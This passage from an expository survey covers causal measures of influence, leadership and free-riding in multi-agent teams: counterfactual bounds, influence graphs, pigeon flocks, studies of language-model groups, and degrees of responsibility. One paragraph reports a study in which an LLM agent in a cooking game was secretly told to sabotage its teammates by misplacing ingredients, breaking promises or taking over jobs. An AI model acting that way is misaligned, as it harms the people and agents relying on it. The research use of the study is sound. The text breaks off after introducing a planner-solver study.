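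Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how sensitive agent-specific effects are to errors in the agents' policies, using a task whose true causal model they knew. Six agents start at one point and cross a grid in four steps, going up, down or straight on. They succeed if two finish at each of the three end points. Each agent follows a shared rule for spreading out but sometimes moves at random, from 5 percent of the time for the most reliable agent to 30 percent for the least.

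The researchers generated 500 failed runs and selected 854 alternative actions that would probably have led to success. They then recalculated the agent-specific effects with wrong figures for how often each agent moves at random. With errors of up to 5 percentage points, the estimates stayed fairly close to the true values, especially where the true effect was small. For the most reliable agent, an error of that size could double its assumed rate of random moves or reduce it to zero. This is encouraging, but the test changed only one number for each agent, and a learned model can also be wrong about how an agent responds to its teammates.

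### Teammates that adapt

Most of the calculations so far change one agent's behaviour and keep the other agents' policies the same. This makes sense for explaining a past run, but it can give the wrong answer about a lasting change. For example, a scout that always goes left might replace the usual one. If the carrier keeps its old policy, the usual scout's replacement effect is −0.05. If the carrier learns that the new scout always goes left, it can do the same. The team then always scores, and the replacement effect is −0.15.

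*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents choose their policies, so they know about it and can take it into account. A post-policy intervention happens afterwards, so the agents can't adapt, even if their policies no longer make sense, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also covers cases where each agent knows about only some of the interventions.

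To answer a pre-policy question, an analyst has to retrain the teammates or model how they learn. People are harder to model this way. A clinician who sees several bad proposals from an AI may override it more often, but in the sepsis simulation the clinician's trust is a fixed number. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave changing policies to future research.

### Two carriers that no experiment can tell apart

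Suppose that all these assumptions hold and that the carrier goes left half the time whatever the scout does. An analyst who forced the scout's move a million times would find an average effect of zero, but two different kinds of carrier would produce this result. One tosses a coin to choose a side and ignores the scout. The other tosses a coin to decide whether to copy the scout or do the opposite, so changing the scout's move would change this carrier's choice whatever the coin shows.

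The second carrier behaves like the one with the memory, except that its coin tosses aren't recorded. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because the coin is tossed again in each run and the analyst sees the carrier's response to only one of the scout's moves.

The same problem affects the running example, with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. In any one run, the carrier's private randomness commits it to one of four responses. The table gives two ways of dividing the runs among them that both fit these probabilities exactly:

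| The carrier's response in a run | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left whatever the scout does | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Goes the same way as the scout | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Goes the opposite way | 0.1 | 0 |
| Goes right whatever the scout does | 0 | 0.1 |

If both agents went left in the recorded run, the carrier's response must be one of the first two. The chance that the carrier would still have gone left had the scout gone right is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, under the first division and 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, under the second. Any value between these two extremes is also possible.

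The uncertainty is much greater for the run in which the scout went left, the carrier went right and the team got nothing. Under the first division, the carrier was certain to do the opposite of the scout, so if the scout had gone right, the carrier would have gone left and the team would still have failed. Under the second, the carrier would have gone right anyway and the team would have scored. The structural causal model introduced at the start assumes the second division, so its conclusion that the scout could have earned the point depends entirely on that assumption.

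The social-influence score avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, but agent-specific effects are still subject to it. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that these effects are not identifiable, even with data from interventions, if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. This is true even of the average effect, which isn't about a particular recorded run.

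The difficulty comes from the mixed run, which depends on both the patient's condition after the new treatment and their condition after the old one. No experiment can show both conditions for the same patient at the same moment.

### Noise monotonicity

To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity. This means that the carrier's options have an order, such as left before right, and that a higher noise value never moves its choice back towards the start of that order, whatever the carrier sees. If f gives the choice for inputs x and noise u, then

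f(x, u₁) ≤ f(x, u₂) whenever u₁ < u₂, for every x

where ≤ means "is the same as or comes earlier than". The full assumption applies this to every action and every state of the environment, each with its own order.

Under this assumption, the chance that the carrier would choose a in situation 1 and b in situation 2, with the same noise, is

max(0, min[F₁(a), F₂(b)] − max[G₁(a), G₂(b)])

Here F is the probability of the named option or any earlier one, and G is the probability of an earlier one. The probability that the carrier would go left whichever move the scout makes is then min(0.9, 0.2) − max(0, 0) = 0.2. Dividing by 0.9, the probability of what the carrier actually did, gives 0.22. The assumption rules out a carrier that sometimes follows the scout and sometimes does the opposite. In the coin example, it leaves only the carrier that ignores the scout.

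Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the behaviour of any team in their framework. Assuming noise monotonicity therefore restricts only what the agents would have done in other circumstances, so no record of what they did can show that the assumption is false. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) describes a similar limitation for outcomes ranked on a scale. Data can contradict some consequences of the assumption used there but can't confirm the assumption itself.

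### When the order of the options matters

With only two options, reversing the order makes no difference, because it amounts to replacing U with 1 − U. With three or more, the order can decide the answer. A toy problem in Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, provides suitable numbers. Suppose that after the scout's real move, the carrier goes left, straight on or right with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and in the recorded run it went straight on. After the alternative move, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The possible answers are:

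| Assumption | Would have gone left | Would have gone right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Noise monotonicity: left, straight, right | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Noise monotonicity: straight, left, right | 1 | 0 |
| Noise monotonicity: left, right, straight | 0 | 1 |
| Gumbel-max model | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A popular alternative, the Gumbel-max model, gives every option its own random number, adds the logarithm of the option's probability, and picks the option with the highest total.

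The order also mattered in the six-agent task. When Triantafyllou and colleagues replaced the true order (up, down, straight) with wrong ones, the errors in the agent-specific effects could be large. Exactly reversing the true order caused relatively little error, as the formula predicts.

An investigator of a real team wouldn't know the true order, and the eight treatments in the sepsis simulation have 40,320 possible orders. The researchers repeated both sepsis studies with five other randomly chosen sets of orders and found similar average results. This supports their general finding that the clinician's part in an effect shrinks as trust in the AI grows. It supports the figures for individual patients less strongly, because errors in individual cases can cancel out in an average.

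For software agents, a developer could save the random number behind each choice and reuse it after changing the scout's move. This gives a definite answer, but it may depend on details of the program that don't affect how often the carrier makes each choice. For example, if the program divides the range from 0 to 1 among the options, listing them in a different order can change the counterfactual.

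### Giving a range

Instead of choosing one causal model, an analyst can report the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model allows. Without further assumptions, these bounds are

lower bound = max(0, [p′ − (1 − p)] / p)

upper bound = min(1, p′ / p)

where p is the probability of what really happened, and p′ is the probability of the outcome in question after the alternative action. With p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.2, they give the range from 0.11 to 0.22. In the failed run, p is 0.1 and the range is from 0 to 1. Bounds are therefore most useful when the recorded event was likely. Rare failures, which investigators often most want to explain, can leave them with almost no answer.

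Assumptions weaker than noise monotonicity can narrow the range. Lally and colleagues use two. The first is that an outcome changes to a different one only if the alternative action makes that other outcome relatively more likely. The second is that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the imagined run, and never makes a possible outcome that didn't occur more likely. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that combining logs with experiments also improves the bounds.

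If the same assumptions apply to the carrier, the range for the successful run shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.22, and the carrier in the failed run would certainly have gone right. But the assumptions also rule out the coin-tossing carrier that sometimes copies the scout and sometimes does the opposite, so they are reasonable only if the analyst has grounds to think the carrier doesn't behave that way.

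Lally and colleagues calculated bounds for several simulated tasks with one decision-maker. On a grid where moves usually went as intended, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.10 without extra assumptions and 0.08 with them. On a much more random grid, the average gap was 0.65 without the assumptions and 0.55 with them. This uncertainty can build up over a long run.

These calculations treat the probabilities as known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in estimating them. If the carrier's 0.2 is estimated from only ten runs, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.56, the range for the successful run widens from 0.11–0.22 to 0–0.62, even if the 0.9 is exact.

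More data reduces only part of the uncertainty. For 100 recorded runs on the more predictable grid, the researchers calculated bounds on the reward that a better policy would have earned:

| Runs used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

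Even exact probabilities leave a gap of 138 points, because they don't show which causal model is right.

Ignoring that gap can lead to bad advice. In a task called Frozen Lake, the researchers looked for better actions for 100 recorded runs, then calculated the worst average reward that any compatible causal model allowed. This was 34.6 for actions chosen using the bounds and −4.8 for actions chosen using the Gumbel-max model. The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many actions would have had to change to reach a given reward. An explanation based on it could therefore attribute a failure to one action when changing that action alone might not have prevented it.

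Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using bounds for their decomposition too, though this would lose some efficiency. An observer could then see when two agents' ranges overlap too much for the data to support ranking one above the other.

### When the imagined run leaves the recorded one behind

Changing an action can make the imagined run very different from anything in the record. Suppose the carrier went to the north end of a warehouse but would have gone to the south end if the scout had moved differently. Knowing that the floor was slippery in the north may not help us work out what would have happened in the south.

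Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for the Gumbel-max model in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the recorded state and action could not have led to any of the same next states as the imagined ones, the record has no effect on the calculation at that step, so the counterfactual probabilities are the same as the ordinary ones. The estimate is then a forecast for runs in general, although an observer may mistake it for an explanation of this particular run.

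This happens because the Gumbel-max model gives each possible state its own random number, so what happened in the north provides no information about the numbers for the south. Noise monotonicity still gives an answer based on the record, because it uses one noise value for every situation. But that answer depends on how the analyst ordered unrelated states, so it isn't necessarily more trustworthy.

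Kazemi and colleagues deal with the problem by considering only imagined runs that can return to a situation where the record matters within a set number of steps. They tested this on a grid where the recorded run had entered a dangerous square at the third step. They found no better outcome with a limit of six steps or fewer, but with a limit of seven the imagined run could reach the goal.

In their sepsis simulation, a limit of three steps was enough to find the best alternative for a patient whose treatment had gone poorly without ending in death or discharge. When treatment had ended in catastrophe, they found better outcomes only with a much looser limit, because preventing it usually meant changing the first few treatments and moving far from the recorded run.

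## Does an influence graph show who leads and who follows?

An influence graph is a diagram of the scores for pairs of agents. Each node is an agent (or a single step, in graphs that developers use to locate failures). An arrow from the scout to the carrier means that the scout influences the carrier, and a thicker arrow means a higher score. Whether the agent with the thickest outgoing arrows is the leader depends on what the scores measure.

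### From scores to arrows

Pieroth and colleagues score each pair of agents by how much one could change the other's expected reward. Their basic quantity is the impact sample of agent i on agent j:

U(i → j) = max Qⱼ(s, a) − min Qⱼ(s, a)

Here Qⱼ(s, a) is agent j's expected long-run reward if the agents take joint action a in situation s and then follow their policies. The maximum and minimum range over every action available to agent i, while the other agents' actions at that step stay the same.

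An impact sample describes one moment. The state impact measurement averages samples over the joint actions the agents might choose in one situation. The total impact measurement also averages over situations, weighted by how often the team is in each. The results for all pairs of agents form a matrix, with a row for each influencing agent and a column for each influenced agent. The diagonal contains each agent's impact on its own reward.

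Suppose two robots, A and B, have separate rewards and these impacts:

| | On A's reward | On B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A's impact | 4 | 8 |
| B's impact | 1 | 2 |

An analyst can normalise this matrix in two ways before drawing the graph. Dividing each row by its total shows how an agent's impact is spread over the team. Both rows become 0.33 and 0.67, which hides that A has four times as much impact as B. Dividing each column by its total shows which agents matter most to a particular agent. Both columns become 0.8 and 0.2, which shows A's larger impact but hides that the total impact on B is twice that on A. Readers of a normalised graph therefore need the original totals too.

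The values of Q are usually estimates from a learned model. Pieroth and colleagues prove that the error in a total impact is at most twice the largest error in Q. If the estimates of Q may be wrong by up to 0.5, each impact may be wrong by up to 1. An arrow of 0.8 could then represent a true impact of zero, and the analyst can be sure which of two impacts is larger only if their estimates differ by more than 2.

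Errors in Q also tend to add arrows to the graph. The influence measure is a maximum minus a minimum, which can't be negative, so random errors make an agent with no influence look as if it has some. The researchers saw this in small random environments with five agents, where they could calculate the true impacts. Their estimates improved over time, but the final errors were largest when few of the agents depended on each other.

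They also tested the method on a game in which three agents collect coins on a grid. Each coin belongs to one agent, but whoever picks it up gets one point. If agent 1 takes another agent's coin, the owner loses two points. The same happens if agent 2 takes agent 3's coin, but other thefts don't affect the owner's score. The agents learned to grab every coin they could. The estimated graph matched the rules. Agent 1 had a high impact on all three agents, agent 2 on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself. The method was given the situations, actions and rewards, but not the rules.

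### Power and its use

In the coin game, the agent with the most influence has thick arrows because it can steal coins, but it doesn't lead anyone. Because an impact is never negative, an arrow looks the same whether the agent tends to help its teammate or harm it.

Suppose a teammate's expected reward is 10 after an agent's best action and 2 after its worst. The agent's impact is the difference, 8, whether it always acts well, always acts badly or picks at random. The score therefore measures how much the agent could change the teammate's expected reward, not what it actually does. The social-influence score of Jaques and colleagues measures how a teammate responds to the moves an agent actually makes, so it falls to zero for a scout that always goes left.

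An analyst could show both by reporting the range along with the teammate's expected reward after the agent's real actions. An expected reward of 9.5 in a range from 2 to 10 would mean the agent nearly always uses its power to help. But the estimate of 2 is unreliable if a well-trained agent never takes its worst action. Pieroth and colleagues assume for their guarantees that every agent takes every action at least occasionally.

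In a fully cooperative team, the agents share a reward, so Qⱼ is the same for every j and each agent has exactly the same impact on all its teammates. The matrix therefore ranks the agents by impact but doesn't show who affects whom.

That ranking can put a follower above a leader. The scout has an impact of 0.1 on the team's chance of a point. The carrier moves second and can reduce that chance from 1 to 0, an impact of 1. Dividing by the column totals gives the scout 0.09 and the carrier 0.91, although the carrier follows the scout. To show leading and following in such a team, the arrows have to measure effects on behaviour, such as the 0.7 change in the carrier's chance of going left when somebody forces the scout's move.

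### What a single graph leaves out

An agent that opens a gate once in a hundred steps might have an impact of 8 at that step and none at the others. Its total impact, averaged over all hundred steps, is 0.08, so it ranks below an agent with a constant, trivial impact of 0.1. Drawing separate graphs for different situations avoids this problem. In the coin game, Pieroth and colleagues compared a situation where each agent stood next to another agent's coin with one where each stood next to its own. Agent 1's estimated impact on agent 2 was much higher when it was about to take agent 2's coin. These estimates varied more between training runs than the overall averages did, so the researchers compared the two situations without relying on the exact values.

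Agents may also swap roles. If the scout leads for half of a run and the carrier for the other half, a graph of the whole run has two equal arrows, as if they had influenced each other throughout. In *Detecting intermittent switching leadership in coupled dynamical systems*, Mwaffo, Keshavan and colleagues (2018) note that earlier methods usually assumed constant leadership, although studies of animals contradict this. They keep a running total of an individual's influence on the group and count a change in leadership when the total switches from rising to falling, or the reverse.

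A graph of twenty agents can have 380 arrows, so analysts often leave out the weak ones. Suppose ten teammates each have an impact of 0.09 on the carrier and another has an impact of 0.2. A cutoff of 0.1 leaves only one arrow to the carrier, which then appears to depend on a single agent, even though the other ten may matter more when they act together.

Arrows between pairs of agents can also misrepresent joint influence. If two helpers always hold a gate open for the carrier and either could do it alone, both have an impact of zero and the graph has no arrows. In the exclusive-or case, the carrier's move depends on whether two scouts' moves match, so either scout can reverse it. If that move decides whether the carrier earns a point, each scout has an impact of 1. The graph would have the same arrows if two agents could each earn the carrier a separate point, so it doesn't show that the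 scouts' effects depend on each other.

### Tests for a leader

In the everyday sense, a leader makes a choice that its teammates then adopt. An agent can have thick arrows, or seem to, for other reasons. It may be a blocker that gets in its teammates' way, a messenger that passes on somebody else's choice, or an agent that merely moves first. Interventions can separate these cases:

| Intervention | Leader | Blocker | Messenger | First mover |
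|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent go to the other side | Teammates follow it there | Teammates change route to avoid it | Teammates follow it there | Teammates go where they would have gone anyway |
| Let teammates pass through the agent | They still follow it | Its influence disappears | They still follow it | Nothing changes |
| Make another teammate choose the other side | The agent keeps to its own choice | The agent keeps to its own choice | The agent switches if that teammate is its source | The agent keeps to its own choice |
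| Make the agent wait | Teammates wait, or act without its guidance | Teammates avoid it wherever it stands | Teammates wait for the message | Teammates set off without it |

Real agents can combine these roles, so the results will often be a matter of degree. For instance, the apple-signalling agent in Cleanup changed what its neighbours did, but they did not adopt its choice.

The messenger is the hardest to recognise because forcing its move has the same effect as forcing a leader's. Suppose a planner tells the scout which side to choose, and the scout obeys 95 percent of the time. Forcing the scout changes the carrier's chance of going left by 0.7. Forcing the planner changes it by 0.63 because the scout sometimes disobeys. In a graph based on these two numbers, the scout would rank above the planner whose decisions it carries out.

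Two further interventions reveal the chain from planner to scout to carrier. Forcing the planner changes the scout's move, but forcing the scout doesn't change the planner's choice. If the analyst forces the planner while keeping the scout's move the same, the carrier doesn't respond. The team therefore followed the planner's decision, but the scout still matters to anyone worried about a faulty or compromised agent, because it could send the carrier the wrong way.

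### The pigeon hierarchy

Biologists have drawn leadership graphs too. In *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010) attached GPS devices to homing pigeons that flew in flocks of up to ten. For each pair of birds, they found the time delay at which one bird's direction best matched the other's. If B's direction best matched A's from 0.3 seconds earlier, they drew an arrow from A to B. They kept an arrow only if the match was at least 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical directions.

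About 63 percent of pairs had a clear direction, and the graphs looked strongly hierarchical. Only 3 of the 15 flights contained a loop, in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A. Birds near the front of the flock tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.86. A bird's average delay on flights home also correlated with its average delay on free flights around the loft, at 0.80.

The lack of loops doesn't prove that some birds lead others, because differences in reaction time alone always produce a ranking without loops. Suppose the birds ignore each other and all turn at the same landmark, A after 0.1 seconds, B after 0.3 and C after 0.6. A then appears to lead B by 0.2 seconds, B to lead C by 0.3, and A to lead C by 0.5. Nagy and colleagues showed that randomly drawn arrows would very rarely have so few loops, but this doesn't rule out a common cause.

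There was some evidence that the pigeons were reacting to each other. They seemed to respond faster to a partner on their left, which a shared landmark doesn't obviously explain. The average difference was about 0.2 seconds on two of the homing flights, but less than 0.02 seconds on the other two.

One-way arrows may also have made the flocks look more hierarchical than they were. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) reports that the most common delay between two pigeons was zero and interprets this as mutual influence, which a graph of leaders and followers omits. Both birds could also have been responding to the same thing at the same time.

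Whether a flock looks hierarchical seems to depend on its size as well. Ghosh, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-production cost limits hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks*, analysed flights by flocks of two, four and eight. In their simulation, when the bird ranked i corrects its course towards home, each of the others does the same with probability

Pᵢ = e^(−η(i − 1))

where η is the strength of the hierarchy. If η is zero, all the birds have equal influence, and if it is very large, only the top bird matters. The researchers looked for the value of η that best reproduced the real flights and found that it fell as the flocks grew. Fitting η to the delays between birds gave a similar trend. But the top bird's probability is 1 whatever the value of η, so the simulation assumes that at least one bird always influences the others. It can estimate how unequal the influence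 is, but not whether there is any.

Leadership may also differ across aspects of movement. *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence*, a study of five meerkat groups, measured influence over group direction and speed separately. The two kinds of influence were correlated but varied considerably, so a single arrow could hide that one animal chose the route while another set the pace.

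The pigeon studies inferred leadership from recorded flights, without steering a bird to see whether the others would follow. In other species, some biologists have tested this by putting a robotic animal into the group. The experimenter decides where the robot goes, so a landmark can't explain why its movements match those of the group. Barton and colleagues did the same in a simulation by making the predator move like a pendulum.

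Such an experiment shows that animals will follow something that looks and moves like the robot, but not which animal was leading before the robot arrived. With AI agents, an analyst can avoid this limitation by taking over the actions of the agent being studied.

### A group with no correct answer

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the first of two recent studies of language models, tested which model's opinion a mixed group adopts when no opinion is better than another. Each group had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard, all meaningless five-letter strings. The researchers began by filling each agent's memory with its model's own label.

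At each step, the researchers picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker looked at its memory and said one of the three labels, and the listener added this label to its memory and dropped the oldest one. The instructions didn't mention agreement or a reward. Even so, nearly all the groups the researchers report in detail settled on a single label.

In all seven families, the winning label most often came from the largest or most capable model, followed by the medium one and then the small one. The largest Gemma 4 model won 78 percent of its 108 trials, when chance would have given it 33 percent. The researchers also ran groups with 12 agents from a larger model and 12 from a smaller one, where chance is 50 percent:

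| Family | Trials won by the larger model |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 67% |
| Claude 5 | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83% |

In trials that mixed three models of similar size from different families, the models won 39, 36 and 25 percent of the time, which is too close to chance to identify a leader.

This study measured influence by intervening on which label each model started with. The researchers changed the assignments between trials, so a preference for a particular label can't explain the results. But each intervention applied to all the agents of one model at once. The results therefore show which kind of model tends to win, but they don't provide a graph of which agent influenced which. Models in the same family may also differ in more than their size.

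The explanation for the larger models' success relies on "assertion strength", which Minegishi and colleagues fitted for each model. It measures how much an agent exaggerates the majority in its memory. If one of two labels fills 60 percent of the memory, an agent with a strength of zero says it 60 percent of the time. By their formula, the smallest Gemma 4 model, with a strength of 2.52, would say it 72 percent of the time, and the largest, with 3.44, 77 percent. The larger model's agents still take in other labels, but what they say changes less.

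In the three families with openly available models, the order of these strengths matched the order of wins in every comparison. However, the researchers estimated the strengths from the same trials they were trying to explain, and they acknowledge that this tests whether the strengths are consistent with the results, not whether they can predict them. In the commercial families, the same calculation couldn't distinguish the large models from the medium ones. The researchers' wider theory also fitted poorly in the 7 to 9 percent of trials that the smallest open models won. So the evidence that larger models win is stronger than the evidence about why they win.

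### Influence from a fitted discussion

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) studies discussions of questions with a correct answer. Five agents, all running on the same language model, answered a multiple-choice question and then discussed it for five rounds. Each agent could read everything the others wrote, and gave an estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers used three language models and 700 questions from three datasets, and in some experiments they gave the agents roles, such as a doctor or a careless student.

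They measured influence by fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how opinions change in a group. An agent's next belief is

bᵢ(next) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) Σ wᵢⱼbⱼ]

Here sᵢ is agent i's initial belief and bᵢ is its current one. The stubbornness γᵢ is how strongly the agent's initial belief continues to affect its current one, αᵢ is the weight it gives its current belief compared with the others' beliefs, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that goes to agent j. In this model, each agent's final belief is a weighted average of all the agents' initial beliefs. An agent's influence is the average weight of its initial belief in everyone's final beliefs.

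The fitted model closely reproduced the agents' reported beliefs. In most discussions, one or a few agents had most of the influence. Confident agents tended to have more influence, especially if they were more confident than the others. A statistical model that used measures such as confidence and initial agreement with the group identified the most influential agent about 90 percent of the time. Agents that put more probability on the correct answer also tended to have more influence, but this link was weaker.

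Bause and colleagues also report that stubborn agents became the most influential. This result follows partly from the formula for an agent's influence, which includes the agent's own stubbornness as a factor. Suppose two agents have stubbornness of 0.6 and 0.2 and otherwise attend only to each other (both values of α are zero). Their influence is then 0.79 and 0.21. If the second agent's stubbornness were zero, its influence would also be zero, however persuasive its messages were. The correlation is therefore not a separate finding about what makes an agent persuasive.

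The model also has no term for an agent that changes its mind on its own. Suppose one agent answers B from the start, and another switches from A to B because it rereads the question and notices a mistake. The equation can only represent the switch as the influence of teammates who already favoured B. Agents that run on the same language model and read the same question may well correct the same mistake independently, and a close fit doesn't rule this out.

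The fitted influence also differed between roles. The researchers assigned the roles, so this is evidence that changing an agent's instructions changes its fitted influence. They didn't test whether fitted influence predicts how far the other agents would move if that agent had argued for a different answer. An analyst could check this by running five new versions of the discussion, each giving a different agent a new initial answer, and comparing the changes in the others' final beliefs with the fitted weights. Each version would need several runs because the agents' replies are partly random.

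## Can influence scores identify a free-rider?

An agent with no arrows in an influence graph may be a free-rider, but the graph alone can't establish this. A free-rider shares in the team's reward, contributes little or nothing, and could contribute more. The rules of the task determine whether an agent shares in the reward. A low influence score can at most show that it contributed little, and no score for past behaviour can show whether it could have contributed more.

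Cost matters as well. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, starts from the economist Bengt Holmström's model of teams, in which an agent pays the whole cost of its effort but receives only a share α of what the effort produces. The temptation to free-ride exists when

α × value added to the team's output < cost of the effort < value added to the team's output

If the effort takes away more than it adds, the team is better off when the agent stays idle. In a fully cooperative team, each agent receives the full team reward, so α is 1 and the two inequalities can't both hold. A lazy agent in such a team has no incentive to hold back, and is idle either because it learned nothing better in training or because the team doesn't need it.

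### Useful agents with low scores

In a hypothetical warehouse team, four robots can all have influence scores close to zero: a third carrier for crates that need only two, a standby robot that moves only when another breaks down, a robot that puts out the occasional battery fire, and one that clears the corridor at the start of every shift.

The third carrier works as hard as the other two, but its replacement effect is zero. The standby robot does nothing on a day without breakdowns. The firefighter has a very large effect in a few steps, but the effect disappears when averaged over the whole run. The corridor robot does the same thing every day, so its social-influence score is zero, like that of a scout that always goes left. Its teammates have come to rely on a clear corridor, and only stopping the robot would show how much they rely on it.

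Redundancy like the third carrier's seems to be common in teams of language models. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a curve in which a group of N members produces Nᵗ times as much as one member. In published data on human groups, t is between 0.49 and 0.90, but for language models that debate a question it is at most 0.13. Doubling a debating team would raise its output by no more than about 9 percent, compared with at least 40 percent for the human groups. The paper draws only a numerical parallel with human groups and doesn't claim that the agents are loafing. Agents that run on the same model may instead be repeating each other's ideas.

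A free-rider can also score high by getting in the way. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) put four language-model agents in a cooking game and secretly instructed one of them to misbehave about 30 percent of the time. The most damaging version left half-prepared ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, so its teammates had to walk further. In episodes where a teammate identified the culprit, teams served an average of 4.7 soups with this version, 5.9 with one that broke its promises and 6.2 with one that took over other agents' jobs. The researchers didn't calculate influence scores, but an agent that makes three others change their routes would probably score high. An agent that takes over others' jobs creates a different problem, because it looks busy and the agents it displaces look idle.

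### Degree of responsibility

Replacement effects can't separate the three carriers from an idler. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that can. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent. If no such change would make the outcome depend on the agent, its responsibility is zero.

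In their example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the actual result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

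For the crate that takes two carriers, it is enough to take away one of the three. The crate then moves only if both remaining carriers lift it, so k is 1 and each carrier's responsibility is 1/2. Taking carriers away never makes the crate's movement depend on the idler doing nothing, so the idler's responsibility is zero. The table compares the measures for crates of different weights:

| Carriers needed, out of three | Replacement effect of each | Shapley value of each | Responsibility of each |
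|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Three | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The idler gets zero throughout, and the Shapley value is the same in every row. Responsibility rises as the team loses its spare capacity, and the carriers' responsibilities need not add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to check how well a system tolerates faults, because the failure of a component with a responsibility of 1 would change the outcome. A low responsibility may therefore indicate good design in a team that has to be reliable.

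The measure can still give the standby robot a score of zero. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the causal model records only who threw, each child has a responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's responsibility falls to zero, even though his throw would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown.

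A weak helper's score can depend on the model in the same way. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. The voter with 3 votes has a responsibility of 1/2, because those votes would decide the result if the other voter split the 8 evenly. If the model doesn't allow a split, the voter with 3 votes can never affect the result and has a responsibility of zero.

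Failures can reveal more about an idler than successes do. Suppose two of the three carriers have broken down, the third can't move the crate alone, and the idler stands by. If the idler could have lifted the other end, its idleness has a responsibility of 1 for the failure. If its motor was broken too, its responsibility is zero. An observer wants to know which case applies, but the analyst has to specify in the model whether the motor worked before calculating responsibility.

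The idler may also not have known that the team needed its help. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame averages an agent's responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting. If the idler thought there was a 10 percent chance that it was needed, its degree of blame for the failure is 0.1. Neither measure depends on the agent's intentions or on what else it could usefully have been doing, and Chockler and Halpern say that a moral judgement would need both.

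### Lazy agents in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried to stop agents from being lazy by changing their rewards. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) used hand-written rules to withhold the team's reward from any agent that hadn't helped to cause it. In a game where at least two of four predators had to catch a prey together, a predator received the reward only if it had seen a prey just before the catch. In StarCraft battles, an agent shared the reward for damage only if an enemy was close enough. Agents trained this way generally did better than agents that learned independently from the full team reward.

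These rules are a rough guide to who contributed. A predator that watches a catch without helping gets the reward, and one that drives the prey towards its teammates but loses sight of it gets nothing.

Pina and colleagues then trained a neural network to replace the rules. It used recordings of successful games to infer whether each agent's observations helped to predict the team's reward, a form of Granger causality. The network agreed with the rules in 68 percent of cases in the predator game, 67 percent in a tree-cutting game, and 95 and 87 percent in two StarCraft battles. In most disagreements, the network credited an agent that the rules excluded. The researchers treated the rules as the correct answers, so these figures measure how closely the network matched the rules, not how well it identified causes.

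In one test, five agents fought a single enemy. When the agents learned independently, only two ever fired, and the other three wandered. When the network assigned the reward, all five fired. But the researchers acknowledge that a team may not need all its members in a task this easy. They argue that agents that never learned to fight would be useless in a harder battle. That may be true, but they didn't test the trained agents in one, so the three that didn't fire may have been unnecessary rather than lazy.

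Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Lazy Agents*, define laziness by the causal effect of an agent's actions on external states, the parts of the environment outside the agents. They learn a model of how these states change, use it to estimate what other actions would have caused, and reward agents for having an effect individually and together. The method outperformed earlier ones in StarCraft and football games with infrequent rewards. However, the definition could misidentify free-riders. An agent that only informs its teammates may look lazy if the calculation covers just the immediate effects of its actions, and a free-rider may go undetected if it changes the environment without helping the team.

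### A planner and a solver

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, looked for lazy agents in two-agent teams that solve mathematics problems. A planner decides what to do next, a solver carries it out, and they take turns until the planner declares the problem finished. Both agents run on the same language model with the same parameters and differ only in their instructions.

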